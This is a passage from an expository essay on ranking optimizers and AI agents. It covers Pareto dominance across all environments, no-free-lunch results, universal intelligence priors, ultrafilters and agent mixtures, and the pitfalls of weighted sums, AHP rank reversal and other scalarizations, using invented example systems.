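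## Dominance over every possible environment

If optimizers are compared by dominance over every possible environment, with a column for each, no optimizer ever ranks above another. Such a test seems to fix two problems with breadth scores. Two optimizers can tie at 60 out of 100 while handling quite different environments, and their scores depend on which 100 the tester picked. Comparing optimizers in all environments at once would also mean that nobody had to choose weights or a list of tests.

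### What it means to be unbeaten everywhere

The proof comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting for less so that the total stays finite. In the examples below, the first reward counts for 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

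Horizon and robustness do not need separate columns here, because one environment can require a long plan and another can disturb the agent halfway through. The comparison does not cover efficiency, because a policy specifies only what the agent does, not the energy it uses to decide.

Under the standard definition, a policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy dominates it when the value in each environment is treated as a separate dimension. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI, an idealized agent he designed to maximize expected reward across all computable environments (roughly, those a computer program could simulate), is Pareto optimal in that class. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in the same class, including the policy of never doing anything, so the earlier result doesn't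 distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

### How the proof works

Suppose that one policy, the challenger, dominates another, the incumbent. The challenger does better in some environment, so the two must at some point act differently. Take the first history that both policies can reach, after which they choose different actions and the challenger goes on to do better. Some of the rewards after this history must still count, or the challenger could not gain anything from them. Now build a new environment with three rules:

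1. Up to the split, it produces the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent then takes the incumbent's action, it pays a reward of 1 at every later step.
3. If the agent takes any other action, it pays 0 at every later step.

Both policies collect the same rewards before the split. Afterwards the incumbent gets the maximum reward and the challenger gets nothing, so the challenger does worse in this environment and doesn't dominate the incumbent. The new environment is computable even if the incumbent's policy is not, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action, so it belongs to the class. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they protect a policy from being dominated.

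Suppose an agent faces a machine with a left and a right button. The *stayer* always presses left. The *switcher* presses left first, then changes to the right button for good if that press pays nothing, and otherwise keeps pressing left. On any machine whose buttons pay fixed amounts, the switcher does at least as well as the stayer. If left pays something, they behave identically, and if left pays nothing, the switcher loses nothing by changing buttons. The switcher does strictly better on some of these machines, so it dominates the stayer if we consider only machines with fixed payments.

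We can use the proof to build a machine that keeps the stayer from being dominated. The machine gives no reward for the first press. If the second press is left, it gives a reward of 1 from then on, and if the second press is right, it gives 0 forever.

| Machine | Value for the stayer | Value for the switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Left always pays 1, right always pays 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left always pays 0, right always pays 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
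| Patience machine (pays only if the second press is left) | 0.5 | 0 |

Once we include the patience machine, the two policies are incomparable. Ordinary situations can resemble this machine. For example, a gardener who digs up every bulb that shows no leaves in the first week will do badly with slow bulbs.

B dominates C on the five summary scores, and they are the only ordered pair among the four invented systems. But if the two ever act differently at a point that still affects their rewards, C does better in some environment. That single exception means B does not dominate C over every possible environment, however many environments favour B.

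The result also holds for the smaller class of finite-state environments with partly hidden states, because the environment in the proof needs only a finite number of internal states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the result to policies that choose their actions at random. In that case, the new environment rewards an action that the incumbent takes with a higher probability than the challenger does.

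### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready had reached a similar-sounding conclusion about search algorithms in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). A search algorithm looks for a high or low value of an unknown function by evaluating one point after another, never the same point twice. Their theorem is that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions. As Streeter states the theorem, there are finitely many points and possible values, and every function from points to values is equally likely.

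For example, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, so there are eight possible functions. Two algorithms search for a 1, and each may check two points. The first always checks points 1 and 2. The second checks point 1, then point 3 if it found a 0 and point 2 if it found a 1. Both find a 1 for six of the eight functions. Only the first succeeds when point 2 alone has the value 1, and the reverse is true for point 3. No other rule could do better on average, because when all eight functions are equally likely, the values already seen give no information about the others.

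No-free-lunch states that all search algorithms perform equally on average over the full set of functions. It follows that none dominates another, because a dominating algorithm would have a higher average. This conclusion is stronger than that of Leike and Hutter's theorem, which leaves policies incomparable, but it needs stronger assumptions. No-free-lunch depends on giving every function the same weight, whereas Leike and Hutter's theorem uses no weights. If we weight the functions unequally, one search algorithm can have a higher average than another. But adding environments to Leike and Hutter's class, or weighting them in any way, cannot make one policy dominate another.

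*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) distinguishes learning results in which every approach has the same expected performance from "absolute" ones, in which every learner fails in some situation. Leike and Hutter's theorem is closer to the second kind, because its proof uses a particular environment for each pair of policies. However, that environment only has to make the challenger do worse than the incumbent, and the incumbent may do very poorly in other environments.

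The main objection to no-free-lunch is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of an even draw misguided because it makes random data as likely as structured data. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that when the functions in a finite class are equally likely, all algorithms have the same average performance over the class if and only if it is closed under permutation. This means that reassigning the values of any function in the class to the points in a different order always gives a function in the class. Smooth functions, for instance, fail this condition because shuffling their values destroys the smoothness. Igel and Toussaint think that classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet it.

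Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for showing that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that it fits the problems it actually meets, and was never meant as a belief about the world. Knowing that real problems are distributed unevenly doesn't tell us which algorithm to use, since some uneven distributions favour an algorithm that moves uphill when we want to find a minimum. Wolpert seems right about this, so critics of the uniform distribution still have to propose another one.

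### Weights from the shortest program

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, published in 2007, contains such a proposal. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) writes it as a weighted sum over all computable environments:

intelligence of policy π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the value of the policy there. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000, and each further bit halves the weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it chooses its actions to maximize this sum.

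Every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that dominated another would also have a higher score. In most weighted sums, this helps prevent unreasonable results. Here, no policy dominates another, so the order of the policies depends entirely on the weights.

The argument for these weights is that simple hypotheses deserve more belief than complicated ones. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) adds that a uniform distribution over functions puts almost all its weight on functions that are nearly random, while a uniform distribution over programs favours structured functions without favouring any particular kind of structure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the resulting prior "not an arbitrary choice". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent in a wide range of environments but rejects simplicity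 as a basis for the definition. Using degrees of belief as weights in a score seems to need its own argument, since someone might think simple environments more likely and still care most about how an agent does in complicated ones. Samuel Alexander has objected that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although all but a finite number are more complex than that.

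Program length also depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the *universal Turing machine* (an idealized computer that can imitate any other) that runs the program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that there is more than one such machine and fixes one as its reference. Changing the machine changes the complexity of everything by at most a constant number of bits, but a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

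### What a change of weights can do

For predicting a sequence, the choice of machine matters little in the long run, because a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee exists for agents that act. They allow any *universal prior*, meaning a set of weights that gives every environment a positive weight and adds up to at most 1. They prove three results, each for any margin above zero.

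| What stays fixed | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The prior used for scoring | The prior that AIXI uses to choose its actions | AIXI's score can come within the margin of the lowest possible |
| AIXI | The prior used for scoring | AIXI's score can fall below the margin while the best score comes within the margin of 1 |
| Any computable policy | The prior used for scoring | The policy's score can come within the margin of the highest possible |

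The second result is the easiest to prove. Whatever AIXI's first action is, we can build an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

The other two results use what Leike and Hutter call a *dogmatic prior*. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy and gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. An agent with this prior deviates only if it expects very little reward from the chosen policy, so it normally never finds out whether deviating would really end its rewards. If the chosen policy is bad, AIXI will be bad too. For instance, if the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does no better,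 which is worse than random guessing.

If the tester scores policies with the same prior, the chosen policy gets close to the highest possible score, even if that policy is to do nothing. Its own score hardly changes, but it rises in the ranking because policies that deviate from it lose nearly everything. The highest possible score therefore doesn't have to be close to 1.

Changing the weights can likewise reverse the order of the stayer and the switcher. If the patience machine gets 90 per cent of the weight, the stayer scores at least 0.45 and the switcher at most 0.1. If the machine on which only the right button gives a reward gets 90 per cent, the switcher scores at least 0.45 and the stayer at most 0.1. Both sets of weights are universal priors, provided that every other environment gets some share of the remaining 10 per cent.

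These results do not show that all priors are equally reasonable. With a fixed prior, the score gives a definite order, and Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring that the new machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program would not exclude some dogmatic priors. For a margin of 0.001, the machine with the dogmatic prior needs at most 10 extra bits to run the reference machine. The length of the program that imitates the new machine on the reference machine depends mainly on how complicated the chosen policy is, and doing nothing is a simple policy. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the reference.

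Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only the partial answer that if some class of machines is especially suitable for prediction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights. So the phrase "not an arbitrary choice" fits the general preference for short programs better than it fits the weights themselves, which also depend on the machine.

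### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids weights by treating each environment as a voter. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. Only the order of the rewards matters, so an agent ahead by 10,000 gets the same vote as one ahead by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment there is another identical to it except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

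There are infinitely many environments, so we cannot simply count votes. Alexander instead uses an *ultrafilter*, a collection of sets of environments that we can think of as winning coalitions. It must meet four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning coalition.
- If a set is a winning coalition, so is any larger set that contains it.
- If two sets are winning coalitions, so is the set of environments that belong to both.
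- For any set, either the set or its complement is a winning coalition.

The third condition is odd for an election, since two majorities may share only one voter. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that the condition makes the overall ranking transitive. Suppose one winning coalition puts X above Y and another puts Y above Z. The environments in both coalitions put X above Z, so if they also form a winning coalition, X ranks above Z overall. The rule of winning on two criteria out of three lacks this property, so it can produce cycles.

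The simplest ultrafilter consists of all sets that contain one particular environment, say number 7, so performance in that environment alone determines every comparison. If there are finitely many environments, every ultrafilter is of this kind, in line with Arrow's theorem on combining rankings. If there are infinitely many, there are also *free* ultrafilters, in which no single environment is a winning coalition.

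A free ultrafilter determines, for any two agents, which is more intelligent or whether they are equal. The resulting order is transitive, and adding a third agent never changes the order of the first two. This method doesn't require comparing the size of a reward in one environment with the size of a reward in another.

The choice of ultrafilter is still arbitrary. Every free ultrafilter ranks X above Y if X wins in all but finitely many environments. But if each agent wins in infinitely many, some free ultrafilters rank X first and others rank Y first, even if X wins in 99 out of every 100 environments on the list. The construction from Leike and Hutter's proof shows that this is the normal case when the list contains all computable environments. We can build an environment that rewards only X's action where the two agents first act differently, then get infinitely many such environments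 by varying the size of the reward. We can do the same for Y. Any two agents that ever act differently can therefore be ranked in either order by changing the ultrafilter, just as they can by changing the prior.

We can't get around this by agreeing on one free ultrafilter. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but they have also proved, in a precise sense, that nobody can write one down. With a prior, we can at least state the weights and argue about them.

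The method also gives little credit for breadth. Alexander considers a "team" that acts like one agent if the first observation is an even number and like another if it is odd, and proves that the team always ties with one of the two. If an even number means that a chess game follows and an odd number means that a document to translate follows, a program that combines a chess specialist with a translator will be judged exactly as intelligent as one of them. Alexander regards the ultrafilter as a single parameter that absorbs many difficult choices, such as how much risk to accept and how much to discount later rewards. This simplifies the theory, but anyone comparing two actual systems still has to make those choices.

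### Restricting the environments

Dominance becomes useful again when we leave environments out. Removing environments can make an incomparable pair comparable or turn dominance into a tie, but it can never reverse dominance. For example, the switcher dominates the stayer on machines with fixed payments. A single environment ranks or ties every pair of agents, but it is a poor test. Alexander points out that for any agent in a single predictable environment, another agent does equally well by replaying the same actions without looking at anything.

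Different restrictions can also give opposite results. If we consider only patience machines with various payments, the stayer dominates the switcher. Restricting the set of environments is therefore similar to choosing weights, since leaving an environment out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

Restricting the class of environments to *recoverable* ones, in which an agent can make up for its mistakes, has a clear mathematical benefit. Leike studies an agent based on Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability for each environment it might be in, picks one at random according to these probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then updates the probabilities and picks again. Over time, its value approaches the best still achievable from wherever it has ended up. This guarantee is weak if the agent has fallen into a trap, since the best achievable there may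 be close to nothing. In recoverable environments, and with some minor conditions on how later rewards are weighted, the agent's *regret*, the total reward it has missed compared with the best policy, also grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

This test needs no weights, but it is coarse. On machines with fixed payments, the stayer fails because it never tries the right button. The switcher also fails, because if left pays 0.2 and right pays 1, it keeps pressing left and earns 0.8 less than it could at every step. Since both fail, the test doesn't show that the switcher dominates the stayer. It also doesn't measure how long an agent takes to learn, which may matter more to a user than its performance in the limit.

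What counts as "all environments" depends on the choice of framework. Alexander and Pedersen compared four versions of reinforcement learning, in which agents and environments are each either deterministic or random and all rewards are whole numbers. They looked for ways to translate one version into another that preserve which agent does better. No such translation exists for seven of the 12 ordered pairs of versions, and no two versions can each be translated into the other.

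No theorem determines which environments to include, so whoever uses the ranking has to choose. Wolpert observes that people who design search algorithms usually make this choice implicitly, by working on one class of problems. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* makes it openly, by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. Someone buying a chess program can leave out environments with traps, because a blunder loses one game, but someone comparing systems to control a power grid has to include them, because some mistakes there are hard to undo.

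## Turning a profile into one number

Dominance ranks only one pair among the four invented systems, so a buyer who has to pick one needs another method. The usual method is to turn each profile into a single number, using a rule called a *scalarization*, and pick the system with the highest number. Common scalarizations add the five scores, multiply them or take the lowest. Most scalarizations contain *weights*, numbers that set how much each dimension counts. A, B or D can come first, depending on the rule and its weights.

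### The weighted sum

The weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its dimension and adds the results:

score = w₁ × strength + w₂ × breadth + w₃ × horizon + w₄ × robustness + w₅ × efficiency

Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe the weighted sum as the earliest and probably the most common way of choosing among options on several criteria. It causes no difficulty when all the scores share a unit, such as dollars. They write that using it with different units amounts to "adding apples and oranges".

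With a weight of 1 on every dimension, B comes first and A last. If the tester states efficiency in tasks per megawatt-hour (MWh) instead of per kilowatt-hour, every efficiency score becomes 1,000 times as large and A comes first. A also comes first if the tester keeps kilowatt-hours but writes breadth and robustness as fractions, so that 60 out of 100 becomes 0.6.

| Units | A | B | C | D | Order |
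|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the profiles | 85 | 152 | 131 | 94 | B, C, D, A |
| Efficiency in tasks per MWh | 8,077 | 4,148 | 2,129 | 5,089 | A, D, B, C |
| Breadth and robustness as fractions | 50.35 | 33.2 | 22.1 | 34.6 | A, D, B, C |

The order changes because the tester converted the scores but not the weights. Weights have units too. One point for each task per kWh is the same weight as 0.001 points for each task per MWh, so a tester who converts both the scores and the weights gets the original totals. Whether two weights are equal therefore depends on the units chosen for the scores.

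Weights are easier to judge as exchange rates. In the first row of the table, one bit of strength is worth one environment, one hour of horizon, one percentage point of robustness or one task per kWh. Doubling a horizon from 2 hours to 4 then counts the same as handling two more environments out of 100, which few people would accept if they saw it stated. A better way to set the weights is to ask how many environments a user would give up for one more hour. If the answer is ten, an hour needs ten times the weight of an environment.

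A weighted sum also uses a fixed exchange rate between dimensions. Going from 2 hours to 3 changes the score as much as going from 40 to 41, although the first increase may determine whether a system can finish a job at all.

### Normalization and rank reversal

Many testers try to avoid the problem of units by *normalizing* the scores, which usually means dividing each one by the best score in the group. The best scores here are 40 bits, 60 environments, 8 hours, 60 per cent and 8 tasks per kWh. The resulting fractions add up to 4.00 for B, 2.96 for C, 2.83 for A and 2.65 for D. Switching to megawatt-hours no longer changes these totals, because it multiplies both the score and the best score by 1,000.

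The totals now depend on which systems are in the group. If B and C are removed, the best scores for breadth, horizon and robustness fall to D's 20 environments, 3 hours and 40 per cent. D then leads A by 4.28 to 3.67, although A was ahead of D when all four were present. A change in the order of two systems caused by adding or removing a third is called a *rank reversal*.

| Dimension | Leader | Lead with all four present | Lead with only A and D |
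|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | A | 14/40 = 0.35 | 14/40 = 0.35 |
| Efficiency | A | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Breadth | D | 15/60 = 0.25 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Horizon | D | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Robustness | D | 10/60 = 0.17 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Total | | A by 0.18 | D by 0.61 |

Dividing by the best score is the same as using a weight of 1 over that score. Removing B and C from the comparison triples the weight of an environment from 1/60 to 1/20, so D's lead of 15 environments counts three times as much, even though nobody decided that breadth should matter more.

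Another common normalization scores the best system on each dimension 1, the worst 0 and the others in between. When all four systems are compared, A beats D by a total of 2.00 to 1.71. When only A and D are compared, one scores 1 and the other 0 on every dimension, so the size of each lead no longer matters and D wins 3 to 2.

Dividing by fixed reference values instead of the group's own scores would prevent these reversals, since adding an optimizer wouldn't change the reference values. But the reference values then act as weights. For example, halving the reference horizon doubles the weight of an hour. Breadth and robustness have a natural reference value because neither can exceed 100. Bits, hours and tasks per kilowatt-hour have no maximum, so the tester has to make up a reference value for each.

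### The analytic hierarchy process

The longest dispute about rank reversal concerns the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty described in a 1980 book. The user compares the options two at a time on each criterion and rates how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The method converts these ratings into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion, then ranks the options by a weighted sum of their shares.

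In 1983, Belton and Gear published an example in which adding a copy of one option changes the winner. Triantaphyllou and colleagues give the full example, which has three equally weighted criteria. The options are called P, Q and R here.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Result with three options | Result with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
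| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

Q is slightly ahead of P at first, but adding a copy of Q puts P well ahead of both Q and the copy. The copy raises the total on criterion 1 from 11 to 20, so Q's share falls from 9/11 to 9/20. On criterion 2, where P is strong, the copy raises the total only from 11 to 12, so P keeps most of its share.

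Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the largest score on each criterion instead of the total. Adding a copy of an option never changes the largest score, so Q leads P by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the copy. However, this normalization reversed A and D, and it fails whenever the option with the largest score on a criterion joins or leaves. Saaty and Vargas published a counterexample to it in 1984.

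Saaty also objected that a comparison should not include identical options. That rule would exclude the copy of Q but not a near-copy. James Dyer used a near-copy that scores 8, 1 and 8 instead of 9, 1 and 9. It has nearly the same effect, putting P ahead of Q by 0.37 to 0.30. Comparisons of AI systems often contain near-copies, because developers release several versions of one model. Adding a second version of B doesn't change what A or B can do, so it should not change their order.

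In 1985, Belton and Gear replied that the weights have to change along with the normalization. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) likewise attributes the reversals to a missing link between weighting and normalization. In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990), Dyer called the rankings arbitrary and objected to the assumption that users can weight the criteria independently of what lies below them in the hierarchy. Saying that strength matters twice as much as breadth does not specify how many bits correspond to how many environments. If the method sets that exchange rate from the options present, adding or removing options can change the answer.

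The same separation explains an odder case that Finan and Hurley reported in 2002, in which removing a criterion that doesn't distinguish between the options changes their order. Suppose robustness shares half the total weight with a test on which all systems do equally well. Dropping that test gives robustness the whole half, which may change the winner.

Belton and Gear adopted a rule in 1985 that keeps the product of weight and normalized score the same for existing options when a new one arrives, which is equivalent to fixing the weights once and never normalizing again. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that the order can still reverse. They take two options with shares of (0.20, 0.35, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.10) and give the criteria equal weights while only one option is present. If they start with the first option, the second wins by 3.19 to 3.00. If they start with the second,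 the first wins by 4.67 to 3.00. But a later option doesn't change the order of earlier ones in either calculation. The winners differ because "equal weights" are relative to the scores of whichever option came first, so changing the first option amounts to changing the weights.

In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) argues that people's comparisons are too uncertain for Belton and Gear's example to count as evidence. In one of the paper's examples, four options have true shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. Rounding their ratios to Saaty's scale gives perfectly consistent comparisons, but the first three options come out equal at 0.286. Errors of this size do make the gap between 0.45 and 0.47 meaningless, but the reversal happens even when every score is exact. Kazibudzki also cites a 1994 result by Barzilai and Golany that no normalization can prevent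 rank reversal. We should expect this if the comparisons show only ratios, because any normalization must then take its scale from the options present.

### Which systems a weighted sum can choose

However arbitrary its weights, a weighted sum never contradicts dominance as long as all of them are positive. Suppose X dominates Y, and write x₁ to x₅ and y₁ to y₅ for their scores. The difference between their totals is

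w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + w₅(x₅ − y₅)

X is at least as good as Y on every dimension and better on at least one, so none of the brackets is negative and at least one is positive. The difference is therefore positive, and X has the higher total. This is why B stayed ahead of C in every version of the sum above. A weight of zero can turn dominance into a tie. For example, B and C tie if only robustness counts.

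The system with the highest total is therefore always in the non-dominated set. But some non-dominated systems, such as D, never have the highest total, whatever the weights. We can see this by considering the profile halfway between A and B.

| | Strength | Breadth | Horizon | Robustness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between A and B | 30 | 32.5 | 5 | 45 | 6 |
| D | 26 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 5 |

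The halfway profile beats D on every dimension, so its total is higher than D's for any positive weights. Its total is also the average of A's and B's totals, so A or B must have a total at least as high, and so higher than D's. Normalizing only changes the weights, so this also holds for normalized sums. D had a higher normalized sum than A only because B was absent.

Gradually changing the weights can move the lead from B to A without D ever leading, even though D lies between them on every dimension. With equal weights on the raw scores, B leads. If we then raise the weights on strength and efficiency together, A and B tie at 219 points when those weights reach about 3.8, while D has 181. Above that, A leads.

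Engineers have the same problem when they choose among a continuous range of designs, where the non-dominated ones form a curve or surface. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, point out that varying the weights can reach every part of this curve only if it is convex, which roughly means it has no dents. D lies in a dent. Even if its strength rose from 26 bits to 33, no weighted sum would put it first. At 34 bits, it would win for a narrow range of weights. For example, weights of 1 on strength, 0.65 on robustness and zero on the rest would give D 60 points, A 59.5 and B 59.

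### Mixing two systems

If someone could build the halfway system, D would be a poor choice anyway, so it would matter less that D never wins. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, construct systems of this kind, called mixtures, for agents that learn from rewards. At the start of each interaction, the mixture draws one of its component agents at random and acts as that agent until the end. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the components' expected rewards, weighted by their chances of being drawn. The method is modeled on sortition, the practice of choosing officials by lot.

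This is easy to program, but in the theory an agent is only a function from past events to action probabilities, with no memory in which to store the result of the draw. Alexander and colleagues solve this by having the mixture act as if it did not know which component had been drawn. It averages the components' action probabilities, weighting each component by the probability that it was drawn. These weights start as the chances of the draw, and the mixture updates them by Bayes' rule after each of its actions.

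The stayer and the switcher, the two policies for the machine with a left and a right button, both press left first. If that pays nothing, an even mixture of the two then presses left or right with equal probability. Pressing right rules out the stayer, so the mixture behaves like the switcher from then on. On the machine where only the right button pays, the stayer's value is 0, the switcher's is 0.5 and the mixture's is 0.25. On the patience machine, the stayer's value is 0.5, the switcher's is 0 and the mixture's is again 0.25.

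Alexander and colleagues prove that this averaging holds in every environment where the components have a well-defined expected reward, so it also holds for any intelligence score that is a weighted sum of such rewards, including Legg and Hutter's. In any such environment, a mixture can't do worse than its worst component. If the five columns of the profile table were expected rewards in five environments, an even mixture of A and B would dominate D, and someone who cared only about average reward would have no reason to choose D.

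The columns aren't expected rewards, however, and bits do not average in the same way. Suppose a coin toss assigns each task to A or B, A's five environments are among B's 60, and each system has its usual strength wherever it works. In the five shared environments, the mixture averages 30 bits. In the other 55 it fails whenever the coin picks A, so it averages 10 bits if failures count as zero. The profile then depends on whether succeeding half the time counts as handling an environment:

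- If it counts, the mixture handles 60 environments with an average strength of (5 × 30 + 55 × 10)/60 = 11.7 bits.
- If it doesn't, the mixture has a strength of 30 bits but handles only 5 environments.

D has 26 bits and 20 environments, so the mixture is weaker than D in the first case and narrower in the second. Even the 30 bits depend on averaging the logarithms. Averaging the probabilities instead, about one in a trillion for A and one in a million for B, gives about one in two million, or 21 bits.

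A uses 1/8 kWh per task and B uses 1/4. If each does half of the tasks, together they complete 5.3 tasks per kWh, which is less than 6, the average of their efficiencies.

So tossing a coin between A and B doesn't produce the halfway profile used in the proof about weighted sums. The proof is valid because it relies only on arithmetic, but its result is a reason to distrust the weighted sum for profiles like these. A user who needs at least 25 bits of strength in at least 20 environments can get them only from D, and no choice of weights will rank D first.

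Alexander and colleagues mix environments as well as agents. A mixed environment draws one of its components at random. They use this construction to prove that, under weak technical conditions, any intelligence measure based on average performance across environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. Choosing weights over environments therefore amounts to choosing a single test. An agent can't pass this test by replaying a fixed list of actions, as it could in a single predictable environment, because it doesn't know in advance which component it will meet.

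### The weighted minimum

Someone who needs a system without a serious weakness can set a target for each dimension, divide each score by its target and judge the system by its lowest result:

score = the lowest of strength/t₁, breadth/t₂, horizon/t₃, robustness/t₄ and efficiency/t₅

The weights are 1 divided by the targets. This *weighted minimum* is closely related to Chebyshev scalarization, which scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal profile. If the targets equal D's own scores, D ranks first.

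| System | Strength/26 | Breadth/20 | Horizon/3 | Robustness/40 | Efficiency/5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.77 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.58 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted minimum can give the top score to any non-dominated system with positive scores, including those in the dents that a weighted sum misses. If we use the system's own scores as targets, it gets exactly 1. Another system can get 1 or more only by matching or exceeding it on every dimension, and then it would have the same profile or dominate it. This also makes the result easy to rig, since anyone who wants D to win can copy D's scores into the targets. The targets are therefore meaningful only if the user sets them before seeing the scores.

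Designers of optimization algorithms avoid choosing a single set of weights by using many. *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Giagkiozis and Fleming, 2015) describes methods that use a scalarizing function to split a problem with several objectives into a set of single-objective problems. Together, the solutions approximate the whole set of non-dominated options, from which someone can then choose. A buyer comparing four finished systems doesn't need this, because they can quickly check all six pairs for dominance.

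The weighted minimum depends only on the weakest dimension. Against D's targets, A would still get 0.25 if its strength rose from 40 bits to 80. An optimizer can also tie with one it dominates. With targets of 10 bits, 20 environments, 2 hours, 100 per cent and 1 task per kWh, B and C both get 0.6 because of their robustness, although B is better on everything else. Comparing the next-lowest ratios breaks this tie in B's favour, by 2 to 1.5.

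Taking the lowest raw score depends on the units as much as taking a sum does. In the original units, B gets 4, D gets 3, and A and C both get 2. If efficiency is stated per megawatt-hour, it is never the lowest score, and the results become B 8, C 4, D 3 and A 2, which moves C ahead of D. Targets such as "at least 5 tasks per kWh" avoid this problem because they include their own units.

### Products and geometric means

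Multiplying the five scores gives 2,304,000 for B, 360,000 for C, 312,000 for D and 96,000 for A. The *geometric mean*, here the fifth root of the product, gives the same order in more manageable figures of 18.7, 12.9, 12.6 and 9.9. Stating efficiency per megawatt-hour multiplies all four products by 1,000, so B still has 24 times A's product. Normalizing doesn't cause rank reversals either, because dividing a column by any positive number divides every product by that number. Triantaphyllou and colleagues note that some people call the method "dimensionless analysis".

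The product can rank options differently from the weighted sum even when all the scores have the same unit. Triantaphyllou and colleagues compare three options on four criteria with weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25.

| Option | Scores on the four criteria | Weighted sum | Position by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25, 20, 15, 30 | 21.5 | 1 |
| Second | 10, 30, 20, 30 | 22.0 | 2 |
| Third | 30, 10, 30, 10 | 22.0 | 3 |

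The paper reports a sum of 20.0 for the third option, but its scores and weights give 22.0. After this correction, the first option has the lowest sum but the highest product, because it has no very low score. Its product is only 0.7 per cent higher than the second option's and 6.7 per cent higher than the third's.

Computer scientists had a similar argument about benchmarks. In 1986, Fleming and Wallace argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that summarizing normalized results with the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. Suppose one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 100 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each. If we divide all the times by the first computer's, the second computer's times become 10 and 0.1. Their average is 5.05, so the second computer seems about five times as slow. If we divide by the second computer's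 times instead, the first seems about five times as slow. With the geometric mean, the two computers are equal whichever one we divide by.

The geometric mean is consistent, but it doesn't show the total time a set of programs takes. Someone who runs each program once will wait 101 seconds with the first computer and 20 with the second. The arithmetic mean of the actual times would have shown this difference, because the times share a unit and can be added. The scores in an optimizer's profile have no meaningful total, so the case for the geometric mean is stronger there. Designers of AI indexes also have to choose between the two means.

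The product still contains weights, in the form of exponents:

score = strength^w₁ × breadth^w₂ × horizon^w₃ × robustness^w₄ × efficiency^w₅

The plain product sets every exponent to 1, so doubling any score is worth as much as doubling any other. Going from 2 hours to 4 counts the same as going from 20 bits to 40, although the second change makes the target about a million times smaller. With exponents of 4 on strength and efficiency and 1 on the rest, A overtakes B. Changing the units doesn't affect the order, whatever the exponents. A theorem about unlike scales shows that, under certain conditions, only rules of this form have that property, but it doesn't determine the exponents.

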